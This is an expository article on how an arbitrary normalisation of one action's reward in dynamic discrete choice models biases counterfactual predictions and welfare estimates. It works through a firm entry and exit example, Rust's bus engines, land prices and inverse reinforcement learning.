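The errors are easy to work out by hand. To simulate a 10% subsidy, the analyst multiplies the estimated reward from entering by 0.9. How much this adds depends on the estimate:

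| | Reward from entering | After the 10% subsidy | Amount added |
|---|---|---|---|
| True model | −9 | −8.1 | 0.9 |
| Scrap value set to 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Fixed cost set to 0 | −113.5 | −102.15 | 11.35 |

Once computed, the amount enters the model like any other addition to the reward, and the model correctly predicts responses to additions. The wrong columns therefore show how the real firm would respond to a different policy. Assuming a scrap value of zero amounts to simulating a tax of 0.05 on entry, while assuming a fixed cost of zero amounts to simulating a grant of 11.35, which is more than the true entry cost of 9. A real firm offered that grant would make 2.35 by entering and another 10 by selling up a year later, so it would enter and leave as often as it could.

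The welfare figures support this reading. A small subsidy is worth its amount times the firm's expected number of entries, with later entries discounted. For an outsider facing high demand, the gain per unit of subsidy is 5.8 for the tax of 0.05, 6.0 for the true subsidy and 7.8 for the grant of 11.35. The gain per unit rises with the subsidy because a larger subsidy leads the firm to enter more often.

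Wrongly assuming a zero scrap value doesn't always reverse the sign of the predicted response. With a true scrap value of 5, which gives an estimated entry cost of 4.25, the analyst would simulate a subsidy of 0.425 instead of 0.9. The predicted response would go in the right direction but be less than half the right size. This matters because applied studies often simulate percentage cuts in entry costs. Kalouptsidi and colleagues cite studies of exporters, supermarkets, nursing homes and makers of hard disk drives.

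The percentage subsidy also fails for an economic reason. The analyst can infer from choices the total return from entering and leaving a year later, but not how it divides between the two. A flat grant at entry raises the total by a known amount, but the analyst needs the split to work out what 10% of the entry cost is worth. The same problem arises when a policy replaces an unknown reward with a known one. If a government took over the whole entry cost, the reward for entering would rise by 9 to exactly 0. An analyst who assumed a zero scrap value would instead calculate a fall of 0.5.

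### A condition for any change

Most changes that analysts simulate have the form

r̃_a = H_a r_a + g_a,

where r_a lists the rewards of action a state by state and g_a lists known additions. H_a is a matrix with one row and one column per state. If it is the identity matrix I, the old rewards carry over unchanged. Numbers other than 1 on its diagonal multiply the reward in particular states, and numbers off the diagonal bring in rewards from other states. The 10% subsidy has 0.9 on the diagonal of H_active for the outsider states and 1 for the incumbent states, while H_inactive is I.

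An anchor error δ makes the estimated rewards of action a wrong by A_a δ, where A_a = (I − βP_a)(I − βP_0)^(−1). When the analyst applies the change to the estimated rewards, this error becomes H_a A_a δ. The error in the anchor action's own rewards becomes H_0 δ. After the change, the predicted choices are right only if the errors still differ from zero by a potential. In other words, the error in each action's reward has to be the one that an anchor error of H_0 δ would produce in the new situation, which is Ã_a H_0 δ. Since the analyst doesn't know δ, this has to hold for every δ, which gives

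H_a A_a = Ã_a H_0 for every action a other than the anchor.

Here Ã_a is A_a computed from the transitions that apply after the change, so Ã_a = A_a if the transitions stay the same. The left side is the error in action a's reward after the change. The right side is the value that error would need to have to cancel against future values, as it did before the change.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues derived this condition by asking whether the predicted probabilities vary with the anchor reward. It contains only the transition matrices, the discount factor and the change itself. The analyst knows or can estimate all of these, so they can check a planned simulation before running it. The known additions g_a and the distribution of the shocks don't appear in the condition, so a change in that distribution doesn't make the predicted choices depend on the anchor.

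For the entry and exit example, the check takes a few lines. Take anchor errors that don't depend on demand, δ_0 for an outsider and δ_1 for an incumbent. Their weights in the other two rewards form the matrix A_active:

| Error in the reward from | Weight on δ_0 | Weight on δ_1 |
|---|---|---|
| Entering | 1.95 | −0.95 |
| Staying active | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The flat subsidy leaves both H matrices equal to I, so the condition reduces to A_active = A_active. The 10% subsidy multiplies the first row by 0.9 on the left side only. The condition fails because that row is now 1.755 and −0.855 on the left but still 1.95 and −0.95 on the right. The resulting error is 0.95, the difference between the true subsidy of 0.9 and the simulated −0.05. It is 10% of 9.5, the amount by which assuming a zero scrap value overstates the entry reward.

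Some changes, such as a progressive tax on unobserved profits, aren't linear in the rewards. The condition then has to hold for the slopes of the change at every reward function that fits the data. Kalouptsidi and colleagues conclude that such changes are particularly hard to predict without further assumptions.

### Percentage changes

The easiest percentage change to predict multiplies all rewards, for all actions and in all states, by the same positive number λ. Every H matrix is then λI, and the condition holds because λA_a = A_aλ. This change makes the private shocks smaller or larger relative to the rewards. It also multiplies the potential by λ, so the predicted choices are right, but the predicted welfare effect generally isn't. Kalouptsidi and colleagues credit this case to Norets and Tang.

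The condition always fails if the percentage differs between actions in any state. An anchor error in one state always moves the estimated reward of every other action in that state in the same direction as the error, so the diagonal entries of A_a are positive (1.95 and 0.05 in the example). The two sides of the condition can then be equal only if the change multiplies the rewards of all actions in that state by the same number.

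Even if a policy changes the rewards of all actions in a state by the same percentage, the prediction can be wrong when that percentage varies between states. Suppose a policy halved every reward for outsiders and left incumbents' rewards unchanged. An error in the scrap value, which only incumbents receive, also affects the estimated reward from entering, with a weight of −0.95. The policy would halve the error in the entry reward but not the error in the scrap value, so the two would no longer cancel. Kalouptsidi and colleagues derive the conditions under which such errors don't affect the prediction. The main case is one in which the states fall into separate groups, such as regions between which firms never move, and a single percentage applies within each group. If every state has its own percentage, the prediction is unaffected only if actions don't influence the next state, in which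 case the problem is no longer dynamic.

The condition is less restrictive in static models because A_a is the identity matrix, which reduces the condition to H_a = H_0. Percentages can then vary freely between states, but they must still be the same for all actions within a state, because even static choices reveal only differences between rewards.

### Changes that are safe whatever the transitions

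An analyst may want to know in advance, before estimating any transition matrix, whether a prediction will depend on the anchor. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove which changes pass this stricter test. Among all changes that are linear in the old rewards apart from known additions, and that leave the options and the environment alone, predicted choices are correct for every possible set of transitions if and only if

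r̃(s,a) = λ r(s,a) + L + g(s,a).

The number λ multiplies every reward, and g(s,a) is a known addition that can vary freely between states and actions. L is a single number added to every reward. It may depend on the unknown rewards, for example as their average. The analyst will then get L wrong, but the error doesn't affect predicted choices, because adding the same amount to every reward gives an agent with an infinite horizon no reason to act differently.

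The "only if" part rules out everything else. The argument is simplest when the new reward of each action depends only on the old rewards of that action. If two actions have the same transitions, the condition requires H_a = H_0, so all actions must share one matrix H. If the anchor action leaves the state unchanged, the condition requires HP_a = P_aH. Only multiples of the identity matrix satisfy this for every possible P_a, so H = λI.

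Some other changes are also predicted correctly under particular transitions, but the analyst has to check the condition to find out which. In practice the useful part of the list is g, the known additions, because few policies multiply all rewards by the same number or add the same amount to each. Many policies make known additions to rewards. Kalouptsidi and colleagues mention studies of college tuition subsidies, payments for scrapping old cars that depend on the model and age, and attendance bonuses for teachers in rural India.

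### Giving one group the rewards of another

Researchers often explain a difference between two groups by asking how one would behave with the other's rewards. Among the examples Kalouptsidi and colleagues collect, one study gave minority women the preferences of white women to examine racial gaps in the labour market, and another replaced the entry costs cement makers faced after the US Clean Air Act amendments with those they faced before.

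If the analyst copies the second group's rewards for all actions, the copied rewards include the whole potential that contaminates that group's estimates. The potential still cancels, provided that actions have the same effects on the next state in both groups (the exact requirement is that the groups have the same A_a). If the analyst copies the rewards of only some actions, for example by copying only the entry cost, the result mixes the two groups' errors, and the condition fails regardless of the transitions.

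Kalouptsidi and colleagues show the consequences by adding a second, more profitable market to the entry and exit example. The second market has an entry cost of 6, a scrap value of 8 and a fixed cost of 3. They then give firms in the first market the second market's entry cost. This lowers the true entry cost in the first market from 9 to 6, which adds 3 to the reward from entering.

An analyst who sets the scrap value to zero in both markets estimates entry rewards of 0.5 in the first and 1.6 in the second, and so simulates adding 1.1 to the entry reward. An analyst who instead sets the fixed cost to zero in both markets estimates entry rewards of −113.5 and −63, and so simulates adding 50.5. Each prediction is again the true response to the amount added. The predictions for firms facing medium demand are as follows.

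| | True | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount added to the reward from entering | 3 | 1.1 | 50.5 |
| Outsider enters (87.48% before) | 95.08% | 90.83% | 100.00% |
| Incumbent stays (80.91% before) | 36.86% | 66.67% | 0% |
| Gain in value, outsider | 19.883 | 6.715 | 483.667 |
| Gain in value, incumbent | 17.752 | 5.846 | 457.934 |

If the analyst sets the scrap value to zero, the predicted direction is right this time, partly by luck, although the estimated entry cost has the wrong sign in both markets. The estimated entry cost is the true one minus 0.95 times the scrap value, so the simulated change is 3 − 0.95 × (10 − 8) = 1.1. If the scrap value in the second market were 6 instead of 8, the change would be −0.8, and the analyst would predict less entry when the truth is more. If it were 10, as in the first market, the errors would cancel and the analyst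 would get exactly 3. The error in the comparison therefore depends on how much the markets differ in whatever the analyst has set to zero. If the analyst instead sets the fixed cost to zero, the difference of 2.5 a year between the markets' fixed costs is multiplied by 19, the present value of 1 a year from next year onwards, which adds 47.5 to the true change of 3.

### Removing and adding options

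A wrong anchor reward doesn't affect the predicted response to removing an option, even the anchor itself, if the removal leaves the states and the effects of the remaining actions unchanged. The estimated rewards of those actions still differ from the true ones by a common potential. Researchers have used such predictions to study what would happen if patients couldn't switch medicines, or if workers couldn't get medical care in the first days of an illness.

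Forbidding an action can also eliminate states. If the state records last year's action, as it does for the firm, nobody can be in the state that follows the forbidden action. Whether the prediction is safe then depends on how the probability of reaching the eliminated states is redistributed. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that it is safe when the state consists of last period's action and outside conditions that agents can't influence, as in the entry and exit example and many applied models.

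Responses to new options are harder to predict. Suppose the government offers incumbents a payment of 2 for mothballing their building for a year, after which they are still incumbents. The analyst knows both the payment and where the option leads. Mothballing and staying active have the same consequences for next year, so a firm compares only the immediate rewards. At medium demand, the true reward from staying active is 0.5. If the new option comes with its own Gumbel shock, the logit rule implies that firms would choose mothballing exp(2 − 0.5) = 4.5 times as often as staying active. If the analyst assumes a zero scrap value, the estimated reward from staying active is 0 and the predicted ratio is 7.4. If the analyst assumes a zero fixed cost, the estimated reward is 6 and the predicted ratio is 0.02, so almost no firms would seem to choose mothballing.

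The payment of 2 is known, but it sets the level of the new option's reward rather than adding to an existing reward. The estimated rewards of the old options contain the potential, but the new option's reward doesn't. If the government instead promised firms 1.5 more than they would earn by staying active, all three models would predict the same ratio of 4.5.

The general rule is that the new option's reward must be a weighted average of existing rewards, possibly plus a known amount, and its transitions must be the same weighted average of existing transitions. The weights add up to one and can differ between states. The potential in the new reward then cancels against the new option's future value. Kalouptsidi and colleagues compare this to forecasting demand for a new product, which is possible when its features are a combination of those of products already on sale. The rule does not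 cover an option with consequences that no existing action has.

### The demand for bus engines

One of the best-known predictions in this literature shows how much the wording of a counterfactual can matter. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) studied ten years of monthly records on 104 buses in Madison, Wisconsin, where a maintenance superintendent named Harold Zurcher decided when to replace each engine. The state is the mileage since the last replacement, and the actions are to keep the engine or replace it. Rust estimated the operating and replacement costs, then computed how often Zurcher would replace engines in the long run at different replacement costs, which gives a demand curve for engines.

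The prediction is the same under every anchor if each point on the curve adds a known amount to the cost of replacement, whether that amount is the same at every mileage or follows another pattern the analyst specifies. It depends on the anchor when each point multiplies the cost, as when higher wages raise the price of every hour of labour in an overhaul. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that such a percentage change violates the condition for the prediction to be the same under every anchor.

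The potential Φ explains why. A bus with a replaced engine starts the month in the same position as a bus whose engine has zero miles. The replacement cost at mileage x is therefore the reward for keeping an engine with zero miles minus the reward for replacing one with x miles. Both actions lead to the same future, so the future terms in the two errors cancel and the estimated cost is off by Φ(0) − Φ(x). An analyst who raises the estimated cost by 10% also raises this error by 10%.

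Rust's assumption that operating cost is zero at zero mileage is harmless, because it shifts all rewards by the same constant. His other assumption, that replacement cost is constant, can make the predictions wrong. Kalouptsidi and colleagues point out that it may be false, since both the labour needed for rebuilding and the resale value of the old engine could depend on mileage. Suppose the true replacement cost rises from 8 for an engine with no miles to 12 for a badly worn one. If operating costs are otherwise unrestricted, an analyst who assumes a constant replacement cost will estimate it at 8, its value at zero mileage, and adjust the operating costs so that the model still fits the data. A 10% increase in replacement cost should add 1.2 to the cost of replacing the worn engine, but the analyst adds 0.8.

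Changes stated in dollars need care too, because the model measures rewards in units of the shock scale. Rust found the conversion rate by dividing the actual cost of replacing an engine by the estimated one. For the newer buses this was $9,499 divided by 11.73, or about $810 per unit. At that rate, a price increase of $950 enters the model as 1.17, which is 10% of the estimated replacement cost. The dollar change is no safer than the percentage change, because its size in the model depends on the same estimate. A dollar change is safe if the conversion rate comes from elsewhere, for instance from how choices respond to an observed cost or return that varies for outside reasons. Rust lacked the data on maintenance and operating costs that might have provided such a rate.

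## Predicted responses when the environment changes

A firm's immediate rewards can stay the same when building permits slow down, the market becomes more volatile or the firm discounts the future more heavily. These changes affect where its actions lead or how much the future counts. But each estimated reward includes a correction for errors in future values, and that correction fits only the old environment. Carrying the estimated rewards over unchanged is therefore risky, even though it may seem safer than multiplying some of them by 0.9.

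### The residual reward

With a wrong anchor, the analyst recovers r̂_a = r_a + Φ − βP_aΦ. The last term offsets the error in future values as long as action a leads to an expected potential of P_aΦ and the agent discounts it by β. Now suppose that the transition matrices become P̃_a and the discount factor becomes β̃. Adding and subtracting β̃P̃_aΦ gives

r̂_a = r_a + (Φ − β̃P̃_aΦ) + (β̃P̃_a − βP_a)Φ.

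The first bracket is a shaping term for the new environment, so it has no effect on behaviour there. The analyst's model therefore predicts what an agent would do if its reward for action a were

r_a + (β̃P̃_a − βP_a)Φ.

The added term is the *residual reward*. It equals the discounted potential that the action leads to after the change, minus the discounted potential it led to before.

The prediction is right if the residual reward is zero for every action, or if it is a shaping term in the new environment, meaning that it equals (I − β̃P̃_a)Ψ for every action a, with the same potential Ψ. The simplest case is a residual that is the same for every action and state. A constant anchor error produces one, because Φ is then a constant C and the residual is (β̃ − β)C everywhere.

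Guaranteeing that no anchor error affects the predictions requires a stricter condition. When only the environment changes, the general condition that Kalouptsidi and colleagues derived reduces to A_a = Ã_a for every action other than the anchor, where Ã_a is A_a computed with the new transitions and discount factor. Few changes that matter to the agent satisfy this condition.

### Uncertain entry and a less patient firm

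In the entry and exit example, suppose a new licensing rule lets only half of all entry attempts succeed. A firm that tries pays the entry cost of 9 either way, and if it fails it is still an outsider next year. The potential is 0 for an outsider. For an incumbent it is −10 if the analyst has set the scrap value to zero, and 110 if the analyst has set the fixed cost to zero. The residual reward on entering is therefore

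scrap value set to 0: 0.95 × [0.5 × (−10) − (−10)] = +4.75,
fixed cost set to 0: 0.95 × [0.5 × 110 − 110] = −52.25.

All other actions lead where they led before, so their residuals are zero.

The three models now disagree because they divide the value of entry differently between present and future, and the new rule halves only the future part. If next year's values stayed the same, entering at medium demand rather than staying out would be worth −9 + 5.47 = −3.53 in the true model, 0.5 + 0.72 = 1.22 in the model that assumes a zero scrap value, and −113.5 + 57.72 = −55.78 in the model that assumes a zero fixed cost.

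A fall in the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.90 works in a similar way. The transitions don't change, so the residual reward is −0.05 P_aΦ. For a firm that enters or stays active, the residual is +0.5 when the scrap value is set to zero and −5.5 when the fixed cost is set to zero. For an inactive firm, it is zero.

The residuals are errors in the interest that a firm loses by staying in business. When β falls to 0.90, an incumbent's cost of delaying the sale by a year rises from 0.5 to 1. An analyst who assumed a zero scrap value recorded the original 0.5 as part of the fixed cost, so has no reason to raise it. An analyst who assumed a zero fixed cost has an estimated scrap value that includes an extra 110 for future fixed costs. Those costs are worth only 55 at the new discount factor, but the analyst keeps the 110, so the yearly cost of waiting for it doubles from 5.5 to 11.

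Kalouptsidi and colleagues didn't run either experiment, so the figures below come from solving their example again under the changed conditions, with the true rewards and with each set of estimated rewards. The figures give the probability that an outsider tries to enter.

| Change | Demand | Before | True response | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of attempts succeed | High | 93.6% | 39.6% | 88.4% | 0.0% |
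| Half of attempts succeed | Medium | 87.5% | 27.5% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| Half of attempts succeed | Low | 73.0% | 9.5% | 72.7% | 0.0% |
| β falls to 0.90 | High | 93.6% | 89.3% | 92.9% | 1.0% |
| β falls to 0.90 | Medium | 87.5% | 80.9% | 86.7% | 0.8% |
| β falls to 0.90 | Low | 73.0% | 64.8% | 72.6% | 0.6% |

With a zero scrap value, the model predicts almost no response to either change, because it attributes little of the value of entry to future payoffs. With a zero fixed cost, it predicts that almost all entry stops. In this example the true response lies between the two predictions, but an analyst who compared the models would learn only that the anchor matters a great deal, not which prediction to believe.

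In the extreme case where the rewards are r(s,a) = log p(a|s), every state has a value of zero whatever the transitions and the discount factor, so the model predicts that no change in the environment would alter behaviour.

The opposite extreme is to simulate agents who ignore the future. Kalouptsidi and colleagues cite a study that simulated short-sighted consumers in the market for LCD televisions. With β̃ = 0, choices depend only on immediate rewards, which a wrong anchor distorts. In the entry and exit example, a short-sighted outsider would enter with probability 0.01%, since entering costs 9 and brings no immediate return. Assuming a scrap value of zero makes the estimated reward from entering +0.5 and the predicted probability 62%.

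### Changes in demand

Kalouptsidi and colleagues ran a third kind of experiment, in which only the demand process changed. They made high, medium and low demand equally likely every year, regardless of the previous year's demand. Both wrong models predicted the true response exactly.

| Last year | Demand | Before | After: true model and both wrong models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | High | 93.61% | 86.97% |
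| Inactive | Medium | 87.48% | 86.97% |
| Inactive | Low | 72.99% | 86.97% |
| Active | High | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| Active | Medium | 80.91% | 80.19% |
| Active | Low | 0.48% | 1.17% |

Outsiders now enter equally often at all three levels of demand, because an entrant earns no operating profit in its first year and current demand no longer helps predict next year's demand.

The agreement is exact because, under either wrong anchor, the potential Φ depends only on whether the firm was active last year. The firm's own choice determines that, and the new demand process doesn't affect it. Each action therefore leads to the same expected potential as before, and the residual reward is zero.

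This result covers many applied studies, because analysts rarely let rewards vary freely across states. Kalouptsidi and colleagues consider rewards of the form

r(k, w, a) = θ_0(a, k) + Z(a, w) θ_1(a, k).

Here k is the part of the state that the agent's actions influence, and w is the part they don't, such as demand. Z is something the analyst can measure, such as profit on sales. The intercepts θ_0, which may depend on k but not on w, hold the entry cost, the scrap value and the fixed cost. If w takes at least three values and shifts the expected future path of Z enough, the agent's choices determine the slopes θ_1. The choices still don't determine the intercepts, but the number of missing restrictions falls from one per state to one per value of k, which is from six to two in the firm example.

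Two reward functions of this form that fit the same choices can then differ only by a potential that depends on k, so predictions about changes in the process for w are correct under any anchor that respects the form. Predictions about changes in how actions affect k may still be wrong. The test is again A_a = Ã_a, but the matrices now involve only the transitions of k. Uncertain entry fails this test. An error in the scrap value enters the recovered entry reward with a weight of −0.95 in the observed environment, but the weight would have to be −0.475 in the new one for the errors to cancel.

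Researchers often simulate changes in the volatility or long-run average of market conditions, mostly with models of this form. Kalouptsidi and colleagues cite as examples a study of volatile demand for ready-mix concrete and another of shoppers' long-run responses to prices. They conclude that such predictions are generally sound if the restrictions on the rewards are true.

They could most obviously be false for the scrap value. Suppose it is 12 when demand is high, 10 when it is medium and 8 when it is low, and the analyst sets it to zero at all three levels. An incumbent's potential is then −12, −10 or −8, depending on demand, so the demand process matters. Under the old process, a firm active at low demand could expect a scrap value of 9.2 the following year. When all levels become equally likely, it can expect 10. The model omits this increase of 0.8, so the residual reward on being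 active is −0.95 × 0.8 = −0.76. At high demand the expected scrap value falls from 10.3 to 10, and the residual is +0.29.

The data may not reveal the mistake. With these scrap values, the estimated reward from entering is 0.79 at high demand, 0.50 at medium and −0.26 at low. If the analyst requires the same entry cost at every demand level, the model can't fit the data exactly, and a large enough sample will show the misfit. If the analyst lets the entry cost vary with demand, the model fits perfectly but still gives the wrong prediction.

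### Land prices

Aguirregabiria and Suzuki were among the first to show that predictions can depend on the anchor when transitions change. They proved that the response to a change in the transitions or the discount factor is generally not identified, even if the analyst knows the old and new values of both. In their model, as in the example above, the potential is zero for an outsider and equals the error in the estimated scrap value for an incumbent. The bias they derived is therefore the residual reward on being active.

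The formula shows which applied simulations may be biased. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki consider a study that set exporters' scrap value to zero and simulated a 20% devaluation of the home currency. This assumption doesn't bias the prediction if a firm that stops exporting has only domestic assets to sell. If the firm would also sell a foreign subsidiary, the scrap value depends on the exchange rate and the prediction is biased. They make the same point about the concrete study, where a zero scrap value is harmless only if the conditions that drive demand don't also affect a plant's sale price.

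Setting the fixed cost to zero instead doesn't avoid the problem, because the estimated scrap value then includes future fixed costs. If those costs depend on property taxes, for example, a change in how property values evolve also creates a residual reward.

The numerical example concerns shops that must own land. Two groups of markets differ only in the average price of land, which is 10 in the expensive markets and 9 in the cheap ones. If land costs z this year, its expected price next year is 1 + 0.9z in an expensive market and 0.9 + 0.9z in a cheap one. Setting the scrap value to zero changes the estimated costs in the expensive markets as follows.

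| | True | Estimated with scrap value set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 6.5 + z | 5.6 + 0.04z |
| Scrap value | 0.9 + 0.96z | 0 |
| Fixed cost | 0.1 + 0.03z | −0.767 + 0.1692z |

At a land price of 10, the estimated entry cost is 6 instead of the true 16.5, because it includes only what the owner could not recover by selling. The estimated fixed cost is 0.93 instead of 0.40, because it includes the cost of holding land for a year. In the cheap markets the estimated fixed cost is −0.675 + 0.1692z, so the two groups seem to have different fixed costs even though their true costs are identical.

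To measure how much of the difference in behaviour between the groups is due to land prices alone, the analyst can simulate the expensive markets with the land price process of the cheap ones. In the true model, both entry and staying become less likely at any given land price. Prices will probably be lower next year, so outsiders wait for cheaper land and incumbents sell before their land loses value. Averaged over the new, lower prices, however, the probability that an outsider enters rises from 7.1% to 10.4%, and the probability that an incumbent stays rises from 94.7% to 96.5%.

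With the scrap value set to zero, the predicted changes at a given land price have the wrong sign. At a price of 10, the model predicts that the probability of entry will rise from 5.3% to 7.3%, but it actually falls. Because the estimated entry cost barely depends on the price of land, outsiders in the model have almost no reason to wait for land to get cheaper. They also expect a shop to be more profitable if land will be cheaper in the future, because the estimated fixed cost depends heavily on the land price.

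The residual reward behind this reversal is only 0.09. Next year's expected land price is 0.1 lower under the new process, so the expected scrap value is 0.096 lower, and the residual on being active is 0.95 × 0.096 = 0.09. But a shop receives this false bonus every year it stays open, and incumbents stay about 95% of the time, so such small errors can add up to more than the effect the analyst is trying to measure.

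### Bus routes and mileage

Norets and Tang (2014), in *Semiparametric Inference in Dynamic Binary Choice Models*, proved a general version of the result for models with two actions. If δ is the anchor error, the predicted choices after a change in transitions are wrong unless

[(I − βP_1)(I − βP_0)^(−1) − (I − βP̃_1)(I − βP̃_0)^(−1)] δ = 0.

This condition depends on the analyst's actual error, whereas A_a = Ã_a ensures correct predictions whatever the error. The matrix in square brackets always maps a constant δ to zero, so its rank is at most one less than the number of states. If the rank reaches that maximum, only constant errors leave the predictions correct. Assuming that the anchor reward is zero then leads to wrong predictions whenever the true anchor reward varies between states.

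When the environment changes less, fewer errors in the anchor reward affect the predicted responses. If the anchor action's transitions stay the same and the other action's transitions change in only a few states, the rank is at most the number of those states. An anchor error matters only if it changes the expected potential in at least one of those states.

Norets and Tang's main numerical example is Rust's bus engine model, with a change in how fast buses accumulate mileage, as would happen if the company altered its routes. They held the anchor fixed, setting the reward for replacing an engine to zero at every mileage, and asked how much depends on the assumed distribution of the private shocks. Without that assumption, the data were compatible with reward parameters five times as large as those that generated them. When they also dropped the assumption that operating costs follow a straight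 line, some compatible rewards differed from the originals by more than three orders of magnitude. Yet the predicted replacement probabilities changed little at most mileages. Rewards can therefore be very uncertain while predictions based on them are fairly precise, but this result takes the anchor as given.

We can use the same example to check the anchor. Suppose again that the true cost of replacing an engine rises with mileage, but the analyst assumes it is constant. The potential at mileage x is then the amount by which the analyst understates the replacement cost at x, plus a constant. Now suppose longer routes raise average monthly mileage by half a mileage interval.

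If the replacement cost rises by 0.04 per interval, the residual reward for keeping the engine is just under 0.02 at any mileage below the maximum. The residual for replacing the engine is the same, because a bus with a new engine also drives the longer route. The residual is therefore nearly the same everywhere, so the prediction is almost exactly right even though the anchor is wrong.

The result changes if the replacement cost jumps from 8 to 12 once an engine is badly worn. Suppose the longer route raises the chance that an engine becomes badly worn this month by 25 percentage points. The analyst then adds a false bonus of almost 1 to the value of keeping the engine and none to the value of replacing it. The analyst would predict that the superintendent keeps running engines that he would actually replace before the cost rose.

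In this example, any anchor gives the correct prediction for a brand-new engine when only the mileage process changes. Norets and Tang prove that the probability of replacing the engine stays the same. Keeping and replacing it lead to the same future, so only the difference between their immediate rewards matters, and that difference can be recovered correctly from the observed choices.

### Training an agent on learned rewards

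Researchers often use inverse reinforcement learning to train an agent for a new environment. Rawat and Rust describe the hope that an agent trained on inferred rewards will behave as people would want in situations that the demonstrations don't cover. If the rewards contain a residual, the agent makes bad decisions, which is worse than a bad forecast. Suppose the firm's owner trains a program to run it, using the rewards estimated with a zero scrap value, and the licensing rule then changes. At medium demand, the program would try to enter 83% of the time, while the owner would want it to try 27%.

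Learned rewards are much safer to use in the environment where they were learned than in a new one. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* shows that the logarithms of the choice probabilities, used as rewards, correctly measure how much better one decision rule is than another in the observed environment, because the estimated value of every rule is off by the same amount, Φ(s). In a new environment, the errors generally differ between rules, so they don't cancel when the rules are compared.

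*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) proposes a method meant to overcome this. One network learns to tell the demonstrator's moves from the agent's, while the agent learns to make moves that the network can't tell from the demonstrator's. The network's score for a move from s to s′ has the form g(s) + βh(s′) − h(s). Ideally, h absorbs the potential and leaves g as the true reward, which the designer can then use in other environments. Kang discusses this as another way to identify the reward, alongside the anchor action.

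The method relies on the assumption that the true reward depends only on the state. Suppose this holds and the learned reward also depends only on the state. Their difference, Φ(s) − β Σ_s′ P_a(s,s′) Φ(s′), then can't depend on the action, so every action available in s must lead to the same expected potential. If the environment is also deterministic, any two states that the agent can reach in one step from a common state must have equal potentials. If chains of such pairs connect all the states, the potential is constant, so the restriction to state-only rewards identifies the reward up to a constant without an anchor.

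In experiments, researchers learned rewards that depended only on the state, then moved a wall in a maze or disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. These rewards could be used to train an agent for the changed environment, whereas rewards that also depended on the action did poorly. Cao and colleagues later gave necessary and sufficient conditions for recovering rewards that don't depend on the action, including in environments with random transitions.

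The assumptions are restrictive. The central one, that rewards depend only on the state, fails for the firm, because an incumbent facing low demand earns 10 by leaving and loses 5.33 by staying. Even when rewards depend only on the state, parts of the environment may not be connected. If a robot works in one of two buildings and can never move between them, the potential can take a different value in each building without affecting behaviour. If someone later builds a bridge, crossing it carries a residual reward equal to the discounted difference between the two values, and the robot may favour one building for no good reason.

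*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* identifies a further obstacle when the reward can depend on the next state as well as the current state and action. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or B with equal probability, and the choices imply an average reward of 1. The reward could be 1 for both outcomes, or 11 for A and −9 for B. If A happens nine times in ten in the new environment, the average reward is 1 under the first assignment and 9 under the second. Other assignments could give any other average. The same is true of every action whose transition probabilities change, so the observed choices alone place no limit on its average reward in the new environment.

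This ambiguity remains even when the anchor is correct, and it affects economic predictions too. In the observed market every attempt to enter succeeds, so we can't infer from the choices what a firm would lose if its attempt failed. The 27.5% figure for entry at medium demand under the licensing rule assumes that a rejected firm loses the whole 9. If it lost nothing, about 82% of outsiders would try to enter.

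## Errors in measured welfare

With a wrong anchor, the estimated value of state s is V(s) + Φ(s). Whether the error Φ(s) affects a welfare estimate depends on how the analyst uses the values. Subtracting the value of s before a policy from its value after the policy can remove the error. The error generally remains when the analyst compares firms in different states, averages over a population that the policy changes, or divides by the level of value. Some of these welfare estimates are wrong even when the model predicts every choice correctly.

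### The level of value

Kalouptsidi and colleagues report changes in the firm's value for their entry and exit example, but not the values themselves. Solving their model gives the values below. In the last two columns, an incumbent's value is off by −10 and 110, respectively, while an outsider's value is correct.

| Last year | Demand | True value | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
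| Inactive | High | 40.2 | 40.2 | 40.2 |
| Inactive | Medium | 39.4 | 39.4 | 39.4 |
| Inactive | Low | 38.2 | 38.2 | 38.2 |
| Active | High | 57.1 | 47.1 | 167.1 |
| Active | Medium | 49.0 | 39.0 | 159.0 |
| Active | Low | 46.9 | 36.9 | 156.9 |

Even the true values depend on a convention, here that the private shocks average zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues instead use Gumbel shocks with a mean of 0.577, which adds 0.577/(1 − 0.95) = 11.5 to every value without changing any choice.

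Choices do determine how much better off the firm is than if it had to take the anchor action for ever. Subtracting the present value of the anchor's rewards from the recovery formula for V gives

V − (I − βP_0)^(−1) r_0 = −(I − βP_0)^(−1) log p_0,

and the right side contains only things the analyst can estimate. An outsider that stays out for ever earns 0, so the 39.4 at medium demand is what a permanent ban on entry would cost it. A ban for this year only would cost −log 0.1252 = 2.08. Both figures are the same under every anchor.

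### Changes in value in a given state

The error Φ(s) cancels when a policy adds known amounts to rewards, as the flat entry subsidy does, or when it removes an option without changing the states or the effects of the remaining actions.

Correct behaviour doesn't guarantee a correct welfare effect, though. Suppose all the firm's rewards, positive and negative, shrink to λ times their old size. The analyst's rewards then contain the potential λΦ, which still doesn't affect choices. But the estimated value is now Ṽ + λΦ, while before the change it was V + Φ, so

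estimated change = true change + (λ − 1)Φ(s).

For λ = 0.9, the error for an incumbent is +1 if the analyst has set the scrap value to zero and −11 if the analyst has set the fixed cost to zero. When the example is solved again with all rewards cut by 10%, an incumbent facing medium demand loses 4.3, but the two analysts would report losses of 3.3 and 15.3. The first overlooks the fall in the scrap value from 10 to 9. The second takes 10% off a value that is 110 too high.

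The error can be much larger when a policy adds the same unknown amount to every reward. Suppose the government charges every firm, active or not, a yearly levy equal to 10% of the entry cost. No firm can avoid the levy, so behaviour doesn't change, and all three models predict this correctly. The true levy is 0.9 a year and costs every firm 0.9/0.05 = 18. An analyst who assumed a zero scrap value would estimate the entry cost at −0.5 and calculate that the levy makes every firm better off by 1. Assuming a zero fixed cost instead would give an estimated loss of 227 per firm.

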